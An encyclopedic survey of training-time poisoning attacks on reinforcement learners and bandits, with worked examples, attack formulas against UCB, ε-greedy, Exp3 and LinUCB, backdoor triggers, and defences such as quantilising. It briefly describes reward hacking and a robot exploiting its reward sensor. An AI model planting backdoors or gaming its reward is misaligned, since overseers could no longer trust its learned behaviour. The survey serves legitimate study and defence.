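# Training-time poisoning of rewards, environments and demonstrations in reinforcement learning

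## How reward-driven agents learn, and where an attacker can interfere

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or learner, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action, the environment changes and the agent receives a reward, a number that represents how well things went. Over many rounds, the agent shifts towards actions that earned more reward. Websites use reinforcement learning to choose articles and advertisements, engineers use it to train robots, and developers of language models use it to improve their models' answers based on people's ratings.

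In training-time poisoning, an attacker deliberately alters the rewards, the environment's responses or the recorded examples while an agent is still learning, so the agent learns the wrong behavior. Some theorems prove that an attacker can take over a learner with very small changes, while others prove that a learner can keep the damage in proportion to the changes. Both kinds of theorem are correct, and much of the apparent conflict arises because they differ on whether the attacker or the learner moves first, what the attacker knows and how to measure the size of a change.

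### Learning from clicks: the bandit problem

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) opens with the example of a news site that shows each visitor one headline and records whether they click. A click gives a reward of 1, and no click gives a reward of 0. The site has K headlines and T visitors, and it cannot observe whether a visitor who ignored one headline would have clicked on another. This problem is called a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machines known as "one-armed bandits", and each headline is an arm. In the simplest version, the stochastic bandit, each arm has a fixed average reward unknown to the algorithm, and each observed reward is an independent draw from that arm's distribution.

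The algorithm only sees the reward of the arm it picked, so it has to spend some rounds trying arms that look worse, in case they are actually better. This is called exploration, while picking the arm that currently looks best is called exploitation. The ε-greedy rule picks a random arm with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the arm with the highest average reward so far. The UCB (upper confidence bound) rule adds a bonus to each arm's average, larger for arms it has rarely tried, and picks the arm with the highest sum. Both rules estimate how good an arm is only from its observed rewards.

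The usual yardstick is regret, the reward the learner gave up by not playing the best arm throughout:

R(T) = μ⋆ · T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

Here μ(a) is the average reward of arm a, μ⋆ is the highest such average, and a₁ to a_T are the arms the learner picked. Suppose a gossip headline draws a click from 50% of visitors and a reported story from 40% (high rates, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple). Showing the story to 1,000 visitors then gives a regret of 1,000 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 100 clicks.

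A *no-regret* learner has total regret that grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per visitor approaches zero. Despite the name, its total regret may keep growing forever. If it grows like the square root of T, it is around 100 after 10,000 visitors and around 1,000 after a million, while the average per visitor falls from around 0.01 to 0.001.

### States, policies and Q-values

In a bandit problem, what the site shows one visitor has no effect on the next visitor. But when a reader stays for several pages, each headline affects how they respond to the next. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving to each next state s′. It usually also has a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement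 Learning* (Murphy, 2024) treats the bandit as the special case of an MDP in which the state never changes.

Suppose a reader is either curious or bored. Curious readers click on gossip with probability 0.5 and on a reported story with probability 0.4, as before. Gossip leaves them bored, while a story leaves them curious. Bored readers click on anything with probability 0.1 and stay bored. Let γ be 0.9.

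A policy is a rule that names an action for each state, and a Q-value is what an action is worth in the long run under a given policy:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

The value of a state is the Q-value of the action that the policy takes there. If the policy is to show stories, a curious reader is worth 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.81 × 0.4 + ... = 4. A bored reader is worth 1. So for a curious reader, the Q-value of a story is 4, and that of gossip is 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. Gossip has a higher immediate reward than a story (0.5 rather than 0.4) but a lower total over the visit. A bandit algorithm, which considers only the next click, would therefore choose gossip.

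In an MDP, regret is measured against the best policy rather than the best arm. When the agent discounts future rewards, theorists often count its suboptimal steps instead of regret, as Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) do in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*.

### Trial, records and demonstrations

An agent can get experience in three ways. In *online* learning, it collects experience by acting in the environment. Each step yields a record (s, a, r, s′) of the state, action, reward and next state. The agent updates its policy as the records come in, and the policy helps determine which records it sees next.

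In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of such records collected by another policy, perhaps last year's version of the site. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) points out that an offline learner has no new data with which to correct its mistakes. It therefore can't correct errors caused by falsified records either. The effect of those records depends heavily on coverage, meaning how well the dataset represents the states and actions that a good policy would visit. If last year's site hardly ever showed stories to curious readers, what the agent learns about showing them stories will depend on a handful of records.

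(The word "offline" has a second use in this literature. The offline agent in Rakhsha and colleagues' work has no dataset at all. It receives a complete description of an MDP, already poisoned, and computes the best policy for it.)

*Imitation* learning copies an expert. The records hold states and the expert's actions, such as the headlines a good editor picked for various readers. The reward is often missing or ignored, as *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, selects the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. This is ordinary supervised learning, so an attacker can poison it by replacing the editor's choices in the records with the ones the attacker prefers. The 2022 tutorial *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* starts from this case, then adds that most reinforcement learners work differently. They respond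 to rewards, so an attacker has to influence them through their interaction with the environment.

### Where the loop is open to tampering

*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi et al., 2022) describes the attacker as a "man in the middle" between learner and environment. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu et al., 2023) splits each round into four exchanges, and an attacker can interfere with any of them.

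| Point in the loop | What the attacker alters | On the news site |
|---|---|---|
| State | The situation the environment is really in | An irritating pop-up turns a curious reader into a bored one |
| Observation | The agent's reading of that situation | A forged cookie makes a bored reader look curious |
| Action | The agent's choice, on its way to the environment | The agent picks a story, the page displays gossip, and the log still lists a story |
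| Reward | The number that comes back | Bots add clicks, or someone deletes real ones |

McMahan and colleagues study a victim whose policy stays fixed. An attacker can interfere at the same four points during training, but a false signal then does more harm because it also changes the policy the agent carries into the next round. Most of the poisoning literature concerns two kinds of tampering: *reward poisoning*, which changes only the rewards, and *environment poisoning*, which changes rewards, transitions or both. When the agent learns from offline data, the attacker edits the log instead and can change any field of a record.

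The reader example shows how both kinds work. In each case the learner calculates correctly from false inputs. Suppose the attacker wants the site to show gossip to curious readers. Under that policy a curious reader is worth 1.4. Showing one story and then going back to gossip is worth r + 0.9 × 1.4 = r + 1.26, where r is the average reward that the learner sees for a story. Gossip is worth more once r drops below 0.14, so the attacker has to lower the true average of 0.4 by just over 0.26. Alternatively, the attacker can leave the clicks unchanged and trigger the pop-up after each story. Stories then bore readers too, so a story is worth 0.4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3, which is less than the 1.4 for gossip.

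An attacker does not need unusual access to interfere. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) observe that large industrial systems pick the arm, collect the reward and update the policy in separate places, and that an attacker can tamper with the data as it passes between them. Often the attacker does not need to break in, because anyone with a browser can submit false clicks. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, Di and Gu (2026) give click fraud and fake ratings as their motivating cases.

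### Who moves first, and how to count the changes

In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018), the learner chooses a probability of pulling each arm. The adversary, who sees the history and this round's true rewards, then sets a corrupted reward for every arm before the learner draws one. An adversary who must commit before the draw is a *weak adversary*. In the model of Jun and colleagues, a *strong adversary* sees which arm the learner pulled and the resulting reward before deciding what to change. It can therefore save its budget for the rounds that matter most. The difference matters only if the learner randomises, because an attacker who knows a deterministic rule can work out the next arm in advance.

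The corruption budget C is the attacker's total change over all of training. Researchers call this kind of quantity the cost when they study attacks and the corruption when they study defences. In *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) show that differences in when the adversary acts can be treated as differences in how its changes are counted. Suppose the adversary always commits first, with a planned change for every arm. Counting only the change to the arm the learner pulls is then equivalent to facing a strong adversary, while counting the largest planned change in each round, whichever arm the learner pulls, is equivalent to facing a weak one.

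The two totals can differ greatly. If an attacker plans to subtract 1 from the story's reward in each of 1,000 rounds, but the learner shows the story only ten times, the total is 10 when counting only the rounds in which the story was shown and 1,000 when counting every round. A bound "in terms of C" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which total C refers to.

Instead of the total change, some authors limit the largest single change, and others limit the share of the data that the attacker alters. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (2019), for instance, lists tampering with about 5% of the rewards as one possible attack. These two measures can rank attacks in opposite orders. Flipping 50 clicks out of 1,000 gives a total change of 50, a largest change of 1 and a share of 5%. Shifting 1,000 star ratings by 0.05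 each also gives a total of 50, but the largest change is a barely visible 0.05 and the share is 100%.

The measured size of an attack also depends on whether one counts altered entries or the agent's visits to them. Rakhsha and colleagues measure changes to the entries of a reward or transition table when the agent plans from that table, and changes per time step when the agent learns online. Altering one entry therefore counts as one change in the planning setting, but as a thousand changes online if the agent passes through that entry a thousand times.

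When an attacker falsifies rewards, regret can be measured on either the corrupted rewards or the clean ones. The two measures can differ because a learner may do well on the forged clicks and badly on the real ones. Di and Gu use the clean rewards, as work on defences usually does. According to *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024), the two measures differ by at most 2C.

### What the attacker knows and what it wants

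In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the environment and sometimes the learning algorithm. In a black-box attack, it knows neither. Attackers' knowledge also varies within these categories. Jun and colleagues' attacker knows which algorithm the site runs but not how popular each headline is. Rakhsha and colleagues' attacker knows the whole MDP but, about the algorithm, only that it learns competently. An even better-informed attacker can read the agent's current Q-values and adjust each manipulation to them, which the 2022 tutorial calls closed-loop control. In open-loop control, the attacker presents one consistent false environment and waits for the agent to learn it.

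An attacker's crudest goal is to make the agent learn any bad policy, and flipping the sign of every reward might achieve this. More often in this literature, the attacker wants the agent to adopt a specific *target policy*. For a bandit, the target is a single arm, and Jun and colleagues count the attack as a success if the learner pulls it in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. For an agent that plans in an MDP, Rakhsha and colleagues require the target policy to beat every other policy by a set margin in the poisoned environment, which rules out ties. For an online learner, they measure how often its actions differ from the target policy's.

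A *backdoor*, or trojan, is a target policy that behaves normally until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears, and then does what the attacker planted. Under the tutorial's definition, the planted policy agrees with the best policy on every state that the best policy would normally visit and goes wrong only on trigger states outside that set, so routine testing is unlikely to find it. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) distinguishes two families of triggers: small patches in the agent's camera image and, in competitive games, particular sequences of moves by an opponent. Attackers plant backdoors by tampering with training steps, often only a few of them. Researchers measure the result by its attack success rate, the share of triggered cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

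### What poisoning is not

A test-time attack targets an agent that has finished learning. The attacker feeds it misleading inputs, such as a camera image with carefully chosen noise, to provoke a bad action. This doesn't change the policy, which performs as well as before once the noise is removed, whereas poisoning changes the policy itself by tampering with training. Backdoors require both tampering during training and a signal afterwards, but they count as poisoning because the attacker creates the weakness instead of finding an existing one.

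The term "adversarial bandits" is another source of confusion. In that older problem, an adversary chooses the rewards, possibly to make learning as hard as it can, but the learner's performance is still measured by the rewards it receives. Under corruption, the learner sees altered rewards while its performance is measured by the true ones.

In reward hacking, the agent itself exploits a flaw in the reward. For example, a site that rewards its algorithm for clicks may end up with headlines that promise things the articles do not contain. Nobody has tampered with the training, so every click is genuine and the corruption budget is zero. The fault lies with whoever chose to reward clicks.

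## Before 2018: changing rewards to guide a learner

The mathematics of steering a learner is older than the research on attacks, and much of it was first developed to help or motivate the learner. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (1996) considers a teacher who can influence a learning student only through the teacher's own actions. The teacher's problem is also an MDP, with the student's current condition as its state. Solving it gives the best way to teach and an upper limit on how far anyone could influence that student. This limit also applies to a malicious teacher, because it depends on the student's learning algorithm.

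### Teaching by incentives

Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, studied a problem they called policy teaching. An "interested party" wants an agent to behave in a certain way but cannot give it orders and can only add rewards. For example, a teacher wants a student to study better, or a shop wants its customers to write reviews. If the agent's own reward in state s is R(s), the interested party adds an incentive Δ(s), and the agent then plans for R + Δ.

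The interested party looks for the cheapest incentives that make the agent adopt the target policy, under these conditions:

| Condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| V_Δ is the expected discounted total of the payments while the agent follows the target policy | V_Δ(s) = Δ(s) + γ × (expected V_Δ of the next state) |
| Limited spending | V_Δ(start) ≤ D_max |
| No punishments | Δ(s) ≥ 0 in every state |
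| The agent strictly prefers the target policy | In every state, the target action leads on average to a next state worth at least ε more to the agent than any other action does |

Once the target policy is fixed, all of these conditions are linear in Δ, so a standard linear program finds a Δ that meets them or shows that the budget is too small. Rakhsha and colleagues' requirement that the target policy outperform other policies by a set margin serves the same purpose as the last condition.

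Choosing a target policy is much harder than inducing a given one. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) proved that it is NP-hard to find the policy that most benefits the interested party among those it can induce within its budget. The proof encodes the knapsack problem (packing the most valuable items under a weight limit) as an MDP in which the agent takes or leaves each item in a row. Taking an item lowers the agent's reward by the item's weight and gives the interested party the item's value, so the interested party must add at least that much reward to get the agent to take it. Finding the best policy within the budget therefore solves the knapsack problem. An attacker that already knows which policy it wants has only the easier problem to solve.

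The ban on punishments raises the cost considerably. In the news site example, suppose a gossip publisher wants the site to show gossip to curious readers, and pays it a bonus d for every page that a bored reader opens. Gossip is then worth 1.4 + 9d to the site, while showing one story first is worth 1.66 + 8.1d. The bonus has to exceed 0.289, and since bored readers stay bored, the publisher keeps paying it on every later page. Counted from the first page, the discounted payments total about 2.6 clicks, more than the 1.4 clicks that the visit yields under that policy. The forger who instead cut the reward for stories by just over 0.26 pays only when the site shows a story, and so pays nothing once the site has switched to gossip.

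The ban on negative payments also protects the agent. Because the payments are real, the agent ends up with at least as much as before. A poisoned learner instead receives a false reward value, and its true reward can fall.

Often the interested party doesn't know the agent's own reward function. In Zhang and Parkes's method, it guesses one that fits the agent's behaviour so far, offers the incentives that would work if the guess were right, and observes how the agent responds. Unexpected behaviour rules out that guess and possibly many others. In their experiments, with up to 20 states and 5 actions, this took very few rounds. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) gave conditions under which the number of rounds grows only logarithmically.

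All this assumes that the agent responds to current incentives without considering what future ones will be. A student might violate this assumption by pretending to dislike homework to get more gold stars. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm fits the assumption better because it learns from the rewards it receives without modeling how they are chosen.

Later authors connected this work to attacks. Rakhsha and colleagues, who studied how an attacker can force a chosen policy on a learner, list policy teaching among earlier work on manipulating rewards. They also note that poisoning is mathematically the same as machine teaching with an adversary as the teacher. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (2024), which continues the work on incentives, lists poisoning attacks as related work.

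### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

Designers also add rewards to speed up learning, which is called reward shaping. A robot rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may wander for a long time before it learns anything, so the designer adds small rewards for progress. These added rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point. In the slides' simplified version, a step forward gives a reward of 2 and a step back gives −1, so an agent can keep accumulating reward by going back and forth forever.

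Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The optimal policy then stays the same, whatever the potentials are, because the additions cancel between steps. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second (after discounting) adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on until only −Φ(s₀) is left. That term depends only on where the agent started, so every Q-value in state s falls by the same Φ(s) and the actions keep their ranking.

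The additions can be large without changing which policy is best. Suppose curious readers have a potential of −10 and bored readers have a potential of 0. The reported reward for showing gossip to a curious reader rises from 0.5 to 10.5, while the reward for a story rises only from 0.4 to 1.4. Always showing stories is now worth 14 and gossip is worth 11.4, so stories are still better by 2.6, the same margin as before.

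Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any change that is not potential-based can make a wrong policy optimal in some MDP, unless it only multiplies all rewards by a positive number. An attacker who wants to change the optimal policy needs a change that is not potential-based, but such a change may still be too small. For example, cutting the reward for stories by 0.1 is not potential-based, but stories remain the better choice. In a bandit, which has a single state, a potential-based change adds the same number to every arm's reward, so the attacker has to change the differences between arms.

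The theorem covers which policy is optimal but not how long a learner needs to find it. Ng, Harada and Russell valued shaping because good potentials cut learning time. Badly chosen potentials could presumably slow down a learner that stops early. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) note in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* that their attack methods would also serve a teacher who wants the agent to learn the optimal policy quickly.

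### Why an algorithm for arbitrary rewards is not enough

*The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) had already studied bandits in which an adversary can assign any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1 to the arms. Its algorithm, Exp3, keeps a weight for each arm. It usually picks arms in proportion to their weights, but sometimes picks one uniformly at random. After each round, it divides the reward it received by the probability of having picked that arm, then increases the arm's weight exponentially in the result. The division gives rarely picked arms more credit when they are picked, so the reward estimates are correct on average.

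With K arms and T rounds, Exp3's expected regret is at most 2.63 × √(T K ln K) for any sequence of rewards. For two headlines and a million visitors, this bound is about 3,100 clicks.

But these clicks are part of the reward sequence Exp3 receives, and an attacker can change that sequence. In *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, Ma and Zhou (2023) point out that if an attacker replaces the real rewards according to a plan fixed in advance, the algorithm runs as it would if the planned rewards were real, so its guarantee holds for the planned rewards.

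Suppose a single-click bandit chooses between a reported story, which 40% of readers click, and gossip, which 50% click. An attacker who prefers the reported story deletes every click on gossip, so Exp3 receives average rewards of 0.4 for the story and 0 for gossip. Each showing of gossip then adds 0.4 to its observed regret, and its regret guarantee limits the expected number of gossip showings to at most about 7,750 in a million. The attacker deletes fewer than 4,000 clicks on average, while the site loses about 99,000 real clicks by showing the story the rest of the time. Exp3's guarantee still holds for the rewards it observes, and this makes the attack reliable. Ma and Zhou used the same guarantee to build an attack on no-regret learners.

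(The true and observed regrets are certain to stay within 2C of each other only if C also counts the deletions planned for visitors who never saw gossip. There are about half a million of those here.)

### Learning when the reward signal may be wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked whether a learner could do better if it knew that its rewards might be false. They had faults in mind more than attackers. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In their model, each state has a true reward and an observed reward, and a fixed corruption function turns the true reward into the observed one. They measure regret using the true rewards.

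Their first theorem is that no learner can guarantee low regret without further assumptions. If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every learner's worst-case regret is at least half that of the policy with the highest worst-case regret. To prove it, they pair each world with another in which good and bad states swap places and the corruption is adjusted so that the observed rewards are identical. The learner can't tell the two apart, so it behaves the same way in both and loses in one whatever it gains in the other. For example, the robot can't tell whether the false reward is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes.

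So they restricted the corruption to a limited number of states, and assumed that high rewards are common and that the agent can move around freely. Even then, they built cases with only two corrupt states in which learners do almost as badly as possible. With 100 states at risk of corruption, the average regret per step approaches 0.99 on a scale where 1 is the worst. This happens both to a learner that maximises observed reward and to one that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones. Because the learner sees a state's reward only when it is in that state, it gets no evidence that a falsely high reward is wrong.

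This is consistent with the later theorems that bound damage in proportion to the corruption budget C, because C grows with every step the robot spends in the shower.

Everitt and colleagues found two ways to help an agent whose observed rewards may be corrupt. One is to let the agent learn about a state's reward while it is in a different state, for example by asking a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is good. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true rewards as long as it can check each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states, in which case it takes the majority answer. This works against a faulty sensor in the shower, but an attacker who falsifies the answers everywhere violates the assumption that at most q states are corrupt.

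The other way is to make the agent less greedy. A *quantilising* agent visits every state, then picks at random among those with high observed reward and stays there. If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the agent chooses from at least 32 states and will probably avoid the corrupt one. Its average regret is at most about 0.06. This method needs many good states. ε-greedy exploration, though also random, doesn't offer the same protection. If one action leads to an uncorrupted state and all the others lead to a corrupt one that looks slightly better, an ε-greedy agent spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state, while a quantiliser picks each state half the time.

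### Tay and the record since

Authors sometimes cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016, as a real example of this kind of attack. Zhang, Ma and colleagues do so in their paper on reward poisoning. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay began parroting users within hours and eventually produced racially charged posts of its own. Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reported that Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people".

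Less is known about how Tay learned. According to its website, quoted by IBTimes UK, "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", which suggests that it learned from conversations. But in some of the offensive posts, Tay was only repeating what users had told it to repeat, which requires no learning. No public account seems to establish that Tay learned from rewards, so although it is a good example of users corrupting a chatbot, it is a doubtful example of reward poisoning.

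No better example seems to have appeared since. Fake reviews and click fraud exist, and Ma and Zhou use them as motivation, but without describing a case in which either changed what a learning algorithm did. No public report appears to document an attacker changing the policy of a deployed reinforcement learner by poisoning its training. Such a case might also be hard to recognise. A company can find bot clicks in its logs, but to show that they changed the policy, it would have to work out what its algorithm would have learned without them.

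## 2018 to 2025: steering bandit learners with small changes to their rewards

UCB and ε-greedy, unlike Exp3, rely on each arm having a fixed average reward. In 2018, Jun and colleagues published the first attack on these two algorithms that doesn't require knowing those averages. The attacker can subtract an amount α from any reward before the learner receives it, but the total subtracted has to grow more slowly than the number of rounds T.

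### Why lowering the rivals is cheap

Jun and colleagues start with an easier case, in which the attacker does know the averages. In this *oracle attack*, whenever the learner picks an arm i other than the target, the attacker subtracts

α = max(μ(i) − μ(target) + ε, 0)

where ε is a small positive margin. The target's own rewards stay genuine. The learner now faces a bandit problem in which the target really is the best arm, and it does what a good learner should: it tries the rivals now and then, and otherwise picks the target. If its regret grows like log T, so does the number of times it picks a rival. The attacker pays only in those rounds, so its expected cost is at most a constant times log T times the sum of the α's, one for each rival.

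The attacker could also raise the target arm's rewards and leave the other arms' rewards unchanged. But a successful attack makes the learner pick the target in almost every round, so the attacker would have to alter the reward that often.

Suppose readers click on a rival headline 60% of the time and on the target 40% of the time, and an attacker can shift either average by 0.3. The attacker can either delete half of the rival's clicks, which lowers the rival to 0.3, or add clicks for half of the readers who ignored the target, which raises the target to 0.7. Either way, the target leads by 0.1. A standard result guarantees that UCB1, a common version of UCB, picks a worse arm at most about 8 ln T / gap² times on average over T rounds.

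| Rounds | Showings of the rival | Cost of lowering the rival | Cost of raising the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | at most 9,200 | at most 2,800 | at least 27,000 |
| 1,000,000 | at most 11,100 | at most 3,300 | at least 297,000 |

With ten times as many rounds, lowering the rival costs about a fifth more, while raising the target costs about eleven times as much.

Making a larger change at each showing can also reduce the total change. If the attacker deletes all of the rival's clicks, it lowers the reward by an average of 0.6 per showing instead of 0.3. But the gap widens to 0.4, so the upper limit on the rival's showings over 100,000 rounds falls to about 580, and the total reduction in reward is at most about 350.

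### When the attacker has to estimate the averages

An attacker who doesn't know the averages might try subtracting the same amount A from every rival's rewards. Jun and colleagues prove that this works only if A is larger than the biggest gap between a rival and the target. Suppose the example had a second rival with an average of 0.9, and A were 0.3. The rivals would drop to 0.3 and 0.6, and the learner would settle on the second one, which still beats the target's 0.4. The attacker would subtract 0.3 in nearly every round, a total of around 30,000 over 100,000 rounds, and end up promoting the wrong headline. It could choose a very large A to be safe, but it would then subtract more than necessary from rivals that were already close to the target.

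Jun and colleagues' attacker instead estimates the averages from the genuine rewards it sees, with a safety margin for bad luck:

β(N) = √[(2σ²/N) × ln(π²KN²/(3δ))]

Here N is the number of times the learner has picked an arm, K is the number of arms and σ measures how noisy the rewards are. With probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's average reward so far stays within β(N) of its true average at every step.

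Against ε-greedy, the attacker makes sure that each rival's recorded average is at least 2β below the target's whenever the learner has just picked that rival. This requires subtracting

α = max(0, S + r − N × (m − 2β))

where S is the sum of the rewards the learner has already received from the rival, r is the new genuine reward, N counts the rival's showings including this one, m is the target's average and β is the margin for the target. For example, let m be 0.4 and 2β be 0.1, so the rival's average may be at most 0.3. If its first nine showings have a recorded total of 2.7 and the tenth reader clicks, the total would rise to 3.7. The attacker subtracts 0.7 to bring it back to 3.

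The margin is 2β because the target's average may currently be up to β too high and may later be up to β too low. Even then, the target stays ahead, so the learner picks a rival only when it explores at random. The usual version of ε-greedy explores with a probability that shrinks like 1/t in round t, which gives each rival around log T showings. Ignoring smaller factors, the cost is at most of order

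(sum of the gaps) × log T + σK√(log T)

In a simulation with two arms, a gap of 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the learner picked the worse arm 6 times in 10,000 rounds without the attack and 9,994 times with it.

Against UCB, the attacker holds each rival at least 2β + Δ₀ below the target. The additional margin Δ₀ is needed to outweigh the bonus, which is 3σ√(ln t / N) in this version. UCB returns to a rival only while the bonus can make up for Δ₀, so it picks each rival at most 2 + 9σ² ln T / Δ₀² times. If Δ₀ is about as large as σ, the attacker's total change to the rewards is at most of order (sum of the gaps + σK) × log T. In one simulation of ten million rounds, the attacked learner picked the better arm only twice.

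### How low the cost can go

If the attacker knows T, it can set Δ₀ to around σ√(log T) and reduce the growing part of the total reward change to Kσ√(log T). Jun and colleagues left open whether an attacker could do as well without knowing T. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) showed that it can, by adding a margin for each rival that grows by 10% each time the learner picks that rival. The margin soon outgrows UCB's bonus, and by Zuo's bound, UCB picks each rival at most 13 times in 100,000 rounds and 17 times in ten billion.

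Zuo also proved the first lower bounds on how much such attacks must change the rewards in total. Any successful attack on UCB with two arms needs a total change of at least order Δ + σ√(log T), where Δ is the gap, so the new attack is close to the best possible. For ε-greedy, the lower bound is of order Δ log T, which Jun and colleagues' attack already matches.

Attacking UCB takes less total change to the rewards than attacking an ε-greedy learner, because the attacker can stop UCB from exploring. If the attacker sharply lowers a rival arm's reward early on, UCB stops choosing that arm. An ε-greedy learner keeps trying the arm at random regardless of past rewards, and each new genuine reward pulls the arm's average back up, so the attacker has to alter the rewards again.

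### Learners the attacker does not know

Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, gave an attack that works without knowing the learner's algorithm. Whenever the learner picks an arm other than the target, the attack subtracts from the reward the estimated gap between the two arms' mean rewards, plus an error margin β for each arm. The amount subtracted is almost always at least the true gap. They prove that the attack steers any learner with logarithmic regret to the target, and that the total change to the rewards also grows logarithmically.

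They conclude that no good bandit algorithm is immune, but the total change to rewards that an attack needs depends on the learner. The constant in front of log T in this total depends on how often the learner tries arms that look bad. Robust learners explore more, so attacks on them need larger total changes. Not knowing the algorithm also increases the total. In simulations, the general attack needed slightly more change than Jun and colleagues' attack when the learner was ε-greedy, and much more when it was UCB.

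Ma and Zhou extended this to no-regret learners such as Exp3. Their attacker knows only that the learner's regret over T rounds grows as T^α, with α at least ½, and must keep every reward between 0 and 1. As in the earlier example of the deleted gossip clicks, it sets the rivals' rewards to 0 and leaves the target's alone. If the target always earns at least a fixed amount ρ, the learner picks rivals at most about T^α/ρ times. The attacker therefore needs to change fewer rewards when the learner is better, meaning α is smaller.

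This fails if the target earns 0, because no other reward can be set lower. The attacker then also has to raise the target's reward, by an amount that shrinks over time. For Exp3, which has α = ½, the best choice is to keep the target's reward in round t at or above t^(−1/4), which is 0.1 in round 10,000. The total change to the rewards then grows like T^(3/4) instead of T^(1/2).

In simulations of a million rounds with a competing arm that always gave a reward of 1, Exp3 chose a target arm with a reward of 0.5 in 98.5% of rounds when the attacker's changes to the rewards totaled about 14,500. When the target arm's reward was 0, Exp3 chose it in 92.4% of rounds, and the changes totaled about 114,000.

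Ma and Zhou also proved that any attack that works on every learner with regret T^α must, on some problem, change the rewards by a total of at least order T^α. Their attack matches this bound when the target always earns at least ρ. In the general case, the gap for Exp3 between the lower bound of T^(1/2) and their attack's total of T^(3/4) remains open.

Low regret doesn't rule out this kind of promotion. If two products sell equally well, a seller who gets the site to recommend only one of them causes no regret, so a defence that restores low regret could miss the attack.

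### Edited logs and personalised choices

Many systems update in batches. Liu and Shroff's example is a news site that serves readers all day and updates its algorithm at night, so an attacker can edit the day's log before the update. The attacker looks for the smallest changes, measured by the sum of their squares, that will make the algorithm rank the target arm first after the update. For UCB and ε-greedy, this is a quadratic program with linear constraints that always has a solution, which standard software can find. All 1,000 simulated attacks, with five arms and 1,000 logged rounds, succeeded. The changes were less than 10% of the size of the original rewards for ε-greedy, less than 5% for Thompson sampling (which draws a plausible value for each arm at random and picks the highest) and less than 2% for UCB.

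Lowering the rivals' rewards no longer always requires less total change than raising the target's. Moving an arm's average takes more change when the log holds more records for that arm, so raising the target's average can take little change if the site has rarely shown it. The guarantee is also weaker, because it covers only the learner's preference for the target right after the update, which genuine rewards may later undo.

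Sites that personalise their choices use *contextual* bandits, which receive a list of features, the context, before picking an arm. LinUCB, a common algorithm, estimates each arm's reward as a weighted sum of the features and adds a bonus for uncertainty. In *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*, Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018) edited logged rewards so that the learner would pick a chosen arm for a chosen context, such as a particular article for a particular kind of reader. They also studied the side effects of these edits, since the weights are the same for every reader and a change aimed at one can alter what others see.

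*Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Roziere and colleagues, 2020) considers attackers who alter either rewards or contexts. In one attack on LinUCB, the attacker plants records with very large feature values in the first batch of data, covering every feature for every rival arm. These records leave LinUCB with little uncertainty about the rival arms, so their exploration bonuses are small. With high probability, LinUCB then picks the target arm in every later round, whatever the context. The total size of the attacker's changes grows like the square root of the number of rounds.

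In *Learning to Attack* (2026), the attacker doesn't see the rewards or the learner's parameters. It alters the arms' features, subject to a limit on each change and a total budget, and uses its own bandit algorithm to learn which settings work.

### Attackers with less control

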